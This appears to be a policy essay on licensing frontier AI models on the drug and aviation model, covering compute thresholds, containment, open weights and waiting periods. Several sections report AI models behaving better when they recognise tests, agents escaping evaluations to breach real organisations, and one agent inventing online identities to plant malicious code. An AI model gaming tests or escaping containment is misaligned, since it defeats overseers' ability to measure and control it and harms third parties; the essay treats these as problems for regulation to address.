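A drug regulator can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. AI customers often fine-tune a model (train it a little further on their own data) or connect it to software that lets it act by itself. Either change can give it abilities the developer never tested. If 500 companies fine-tune the same model and one version starts writing malicious code, a regulator cannot easily tell whether the other 499 might do the same.

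Reviewing every version of an AI model would be as wasteful as repeating animal studies for every grade of an old pigment. The change plans that the FDA accepts for medical software are a better precedent. A developer could say in advance how customers may adapt its model, and rerun some of the safety tests on the adapted versions. This should work reasonably well while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can see and refuse requests to fine-tune it.

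It can also be unclear which firm to regulate. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may choose the safeguards, but it often lacks the staff to test them and information about how the developer trained the model.

Most proposals use computing power to decide which models need review. *Certified Safe* sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which no model had reached when the report came out in 2024. It rates the threshold's declining usefulness as one of the hardest problems, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. Gopher, the best model of 2021 on a widely used test, had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion scored higher on it.

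If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ / (3 × 3) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

in two years. A fixed threshold would then miss it, while a threshold that fell each year would eventually cover many harmless models. Computing power is therefore a sensible trigger for reporting, since a developer knows the figure before training starts. Whether a model needs approval should depend more on what it can do.

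### Tests that a model can recognise

AI testers can measure some dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software, fairly well, but they are much worse at finding harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, to financial regulators' stress tests. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators stress-tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but not against a severe enough fall in house prices.

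A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and never misbehaves in those. In 3,000 tests, it will misbehave about three times instead of 30. If it recognises every test, it will not misbehave at all, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would push the bound even further below the true rate.

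Regulators have already been misled by a product that behaved differently during tests. Software in 11 million Volkswagen diesel vehicles reduced their emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. The company gave regulators false explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them the truth. Volkswagen's engineers built the deception on purpose, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at its developer intending it.

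In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute replayed a test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone therefore does not show whether the newer models are safer or better at recognizing tests.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, study the model's internal workings, and compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. A regulator could also check how developers train a model, much as aviation regulators check how software is developed. But decades of safe flying support the aviation methods, and no AI training process has a comparable record yet, so a regulator would not know which steps to require.

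### What a regulator can see

Outsiders see much of a drug's development. Hospitals run the trials, ethics committees read the plans, and insurers generally won't pay for an unapproved product. A new airliner is also hard to hide, but the EPA found it had been missing most of the nanomaterials on sale.

Frontier AI is in between, because training is easier to detect than use. Training needs a large data centre, so the owners of the computers can usually tell that a large job is running, and *Certified Safe* describes secret training as a relatively easy problem to solve. Once training ends, the model is a computer file that employees can start using that day, and an outsider would see nothing unusual. The report describes unauthorised use inside the company as one of the hardest problems.

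A failed drug on a company's shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but thieves could copy an unreleased AI model, and its developer could use it to build a more capable one. A regulator would therefore need staff inside the company, and employees who report violations would need legal protection. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There are far fewer AI developers than banks, but the six METR staff with employee-like access to Anthropic are still a very small start.

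### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then revealed that its models had breached three other organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). The Anthropic models had escaped a test, according to the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

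More cases followed in August. *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during the British institute's evaluations. One agent invented online identities to help plant malicious code, though the institute reported no resulting harm. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI disclosed two more escapes, including a break-in at a real website.

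A rule that applied only at release could not have prevented these breaches, because they happened during the kind of testing that a release decision would depend on. Requiring more tests without requiring secure places to run them could have made such breaches more common.

Under drug law, regulators review the plan for a human trial as well as the finished product. The equivalent for AI is a check on containment before anyone runs a powerful new agent. This would be easier than judging whether the model is safe for the public, because an inspector can confirm whether a test computer is connected to the internet.

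### Open weights and foreign developers

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can add filters, suspend users or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, it loses these powers, and anyone with modest computing resources can try to train the safeguards away. The regulator cannot recall the copies, so it would have to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version anyone could make from it. This standard would keep some useful models from researchers and small firms, so it seems justified only for models that could do very serious harm without their safeguards.

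National rules also apply only within a country's borders. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines, because the harm from a model can spread much more widely. But strict rules in one country do not always lead others to adopt lax ones. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. Drug companies had a reason to meet the stricter standard because they wanted to sell in both markets, but a government that wants AI for its army has no such reason.

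Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI may not exist yet, but that governments could create them. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, starting in 1906 with powers over products already on sale. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from lighter rules first, though they concede that this is a poor plan if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

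### The Certified Safe scheme

*Certified Safe* describes one form that full approval could take. A Federal AI Administration would certify models much as the FAA certifies aircraft, except that a developer would need permission before training as well as before release.

To get permission to train a model, a developer would describe the model's design, its training data and the security of the data centres. The developer would also forecast the model's performance at several points during training. If the model did much better than forecast, the developer would have to revise its forecasts and perhaps strengthen security. If the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, the regulator could order a pause. Developers would have reason to forecast accurately, because a high forecast would require expensive security and a low one would risk an interruption.

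While the model trained, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and a plan for testing them. This would make good use of several months in which an aircraft regulator might be waiting for a prototype. After training, the developer would run the tests and the regulator would repeat some of them, ideally without saying in advance which ones. The final approval would state where and how the developer could use the model.

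The main difficulty is writing the list of requirements. One FAA rule requires a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain point after take-off, and another requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes. Nobody can yet write a rule of that kind for the risk that people lose control of a model. The Airbus A380 needed 32 special conditions in addition to the FAA's many existing requirements, whereas a frontier model would need special conditions for nearly everything.

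The report grades 12 practical problems and rates five as "deep", including how to write complete requirements and how to show that a model meets them. Certification consists mostly of those two tasks. The parts of the scheme that depend on them are not ready, but permission to train, secure data centres and protection for whistleblowers could be introduced first.

### AI Now's lessons from the FDA

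By contrast, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, finds in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that drug-style review fits particular applications best. A regulator can ask whether a program that reads chest X-rays is safe and works, because the program has a definite purpose and set of patients. It cannot easily list everything that could go wrong with a general-purpose model. For such models, the report suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. The failure of the mortgage companies' stress tests shows that regulators can miss those risks too.

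The report's best point is that requiring evidence makes companies learn about their products. Before the FDA could demand evidence, companies knew little about how their drugs worked and had little reason to find out. A similar requirement would make AI developers study their own products and keep records, which would be useful even if the regulator never refused to approve a model.

AI Now also wants developers to show that their products work. Most proposals for frontier AI cover only harms, so a regulator would have no evidence of benefits to weigh against them. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and testing its value in each would take far longer than testing for a few dangers. Aviation regulators do not ask whether airlines need a new type of aircraft, and a regulator of frontier models could similarly let customers judge whether a model is useful, unless the possible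 harm was large.

The report quotes two opponents of licensing, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call such ideas "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Reviewing applications is less open to that charge than reviewing every model, since most ordinary uses could stay exempt. A more serious problem is that application review would miss people who use a general-purpose model to design a pathogen and developers that use an unreleased model for their own research, because neither group is selling an application.

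### Amodei's June plan

In June 2026 Amodei argued that disclosure laws were no longer enough and proposed rules modelled on the FAA. A qualified third party would test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the results were bad enough.

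The government could use this power only for the four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. These limits would keep officials from blocking a model because they disliked its answers, but the first would also keep them from blocking a model that posed a different kind of danger. The FAA and the FDA are not limited to a fixed list of dangers. An AI law could give the regulator a similar general power and require it to publish its reasons whenever it used that power.

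The plan leaves open whether a government agency or private organisations licensed by the government would do the testing. If developers could choose and pay their testers, the private option would have the same weakness as Europe's notified bodies. The factory experiment in Gujarat suggests that assigning testers at random and paying them from a common fund would be a cheap remedy.

Critics often object that such rules protect large companies from competition. AI Now, which favours strong regulation, agrees that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition between drug companies. Amodei's company tried to avoid this in the framework it published with the essay. The framework covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This leaves a gap in safety, because a start-up that earned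 $400 million and spent $900 million would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Government help with the cost of testing would be a better way to protect small firms.

It is also doubtful whether AI companies should design their own regulation at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's. It finds that OpenAI detailed how federal law would override state laws, but not how anyone would measure risks, set thresholds or qualify assessors. Anthropic's framework is less self-serving, because it would let Congress override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong, but it still leaves others to build much of the system of evaluators.

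A company's support for a rule is weak evidence for or against it. Airlines and aircraft makers wanted federal regulation in 1926, and it served passengers well. A more useful test is whether a proposal would let someone outside the industry block a model that the company wants to release. Amodei's plan meets that test, but only if the testers are independent.

### The November extension

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and proposes that companies be required to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either. Evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee would check the companies' safety practices. Given the breaches in July and August, this is a clear improvement on a plan that concentrated on release.

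The most original idea is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports the waiting period but considers it too short. In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, so they are useful mainly for comparing policies.

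Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher and likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. If reaching a critical level of capability takes six more generations of models, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days. That would give safety research very little extra time, but two weeks could still be long enough to discover that a new model sabotages its work.

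Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time safety requires. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are large. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right about the time needed, no domestic approval scheme would be enough by itself.

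### How much AI changes during a review

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that developers would queue for permission while their Chinese competitors carried on. Axios reports that he called the November plan "regulatory capture".

The pace of AI gives this objection some force. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of task AI can do is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and counts what a model completes half the time. Over a review of t months, task length grows by a factor of

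2^(t / 3.6)

| Length of review | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2-fold |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 7.5 years, as for a drug | 25 | 34 million-fold |

The last row is not a believable forecast. The best public models can do tasks of up to 27 hours, and multiplying that by 34 million gives tasks of roughly 100,000 years. But if a review took anywhere near as long as the one in that row, nobody would still want the model by the time it was approved. A 30-day review would leave the public slightly behind the frontier, and a 90-day review noticeably behind.

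The calculation is much less informative about safety. The model does not change during the review, so the test results stay valid unless somebody invents a better way to use it. METR's measure is also based largely on software tasks, and an AI that can do tasks 1.8 times as long is not necessarily 1.8 times as dangerous. AI testing does not have to take as long as drug testing, because testers don't need to recruit patients and can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Some effects, such as those on how children learn, would still take years to appear, and regulators would have to look for them after release.

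Sacks is right to worry about queues, which can matter more than the official deadline. If developers submit two models a month and the regulator can review only one, after a year 12 models are waiting, and the newest will wait another year. The FDA had a similar problem until fees from drug companies paid for more reviewers. Fees would probably work for AI too, though AI Now warns that they give the industry influence over its regulator.

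The argument about China depends on whether a review delays only a model's release or also the research that leads to the next model. If developers keep working on the next model while officials examine the last one, a 30-day review delays every release by 30 days, but the delays do not add up. A six-month lead would shrink to five months and stay there. But a waiting period that keeps developers from using their best model for research can slow each generation in turn. Those delays could add up to a large share of the American lead, which is a good reason to pair a long waiting period with an international agreement.

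### A sample sequence for one model

The sequence below shows how these precedents could fit together for a model that takes 120 days to train and stays on its developer's servers. The times are illustrative.

| Step | When | What happens | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice of training | 30 days before training | The developer files its forecasts and security plan, and may start unless the regulator objects | The application to begin human drug trials |
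| 2. Requirements | During training | The two sides agree on the tests, with extra ones for unexpected abilities | The certification basis and special conditions for aircraft |
| 3. Contained tests | Days 1–14 after training | Testers run a few copies without internet access, and stop if one tries to get out | Staggered dosing in phase 1, and cages for modified mosquitoes |
| 4. Limited internal use | Days 15–60 | Named employees may use the model, but not to build its successor | Experimental certificates, under which makers fly prototypes without paying passengers |
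| 5. Independent tests | Days 15–60 | Randomly assigned evaluators test the model, and the regulator repeats the most important tests | The Gujarat audits, and the FDA's reanalysis of trial data |
| 6. Decision | Day 60 | The regulator approves the model, refuses it or sets conditions, and publishes its reasons | Drug approval since 1962 |
| 7. Wider access | Days 60–90 | Organisations that maintain important software get the model first, then the public | The staged release of Claude Mythos |
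| 8. Monitoring and updates | After day 90 | The developer reports incidents and makes only the changes it has agreed in advance | Airworthiness directives, and change plans for medical software |

The public would get the model 90 days after training ended, when the frontier would have advanced about 1.8-fold. Most of that delay comes from steps 5 and 7. A regulator could shorten those steps for a model that proved no more capable than those already on sale, much as the 510(k) route shortens review for medical devices. The regulator would have to compare the model with one that had passed a full review.

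Step 1 relies on the regulator to object in time, which was the weakness of the 1938 drug law. This reliance is acceptable for an ordinary training run, but if a developer forecasts a dangerous new ability, training should wait for explicit permission. Step 5 needs a limit on repeated attempts, because a developer that keeps adjusting its model until it passes may only have trained it to pass the test, without making it safer.

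If the developer planned to publish the weights, step 7 would not protect anyone for long, and the regulator could not withdraw the model in step 8. The evaluators would have to try to remove the safeguards in step 5, and the decision on day 60 would be final.
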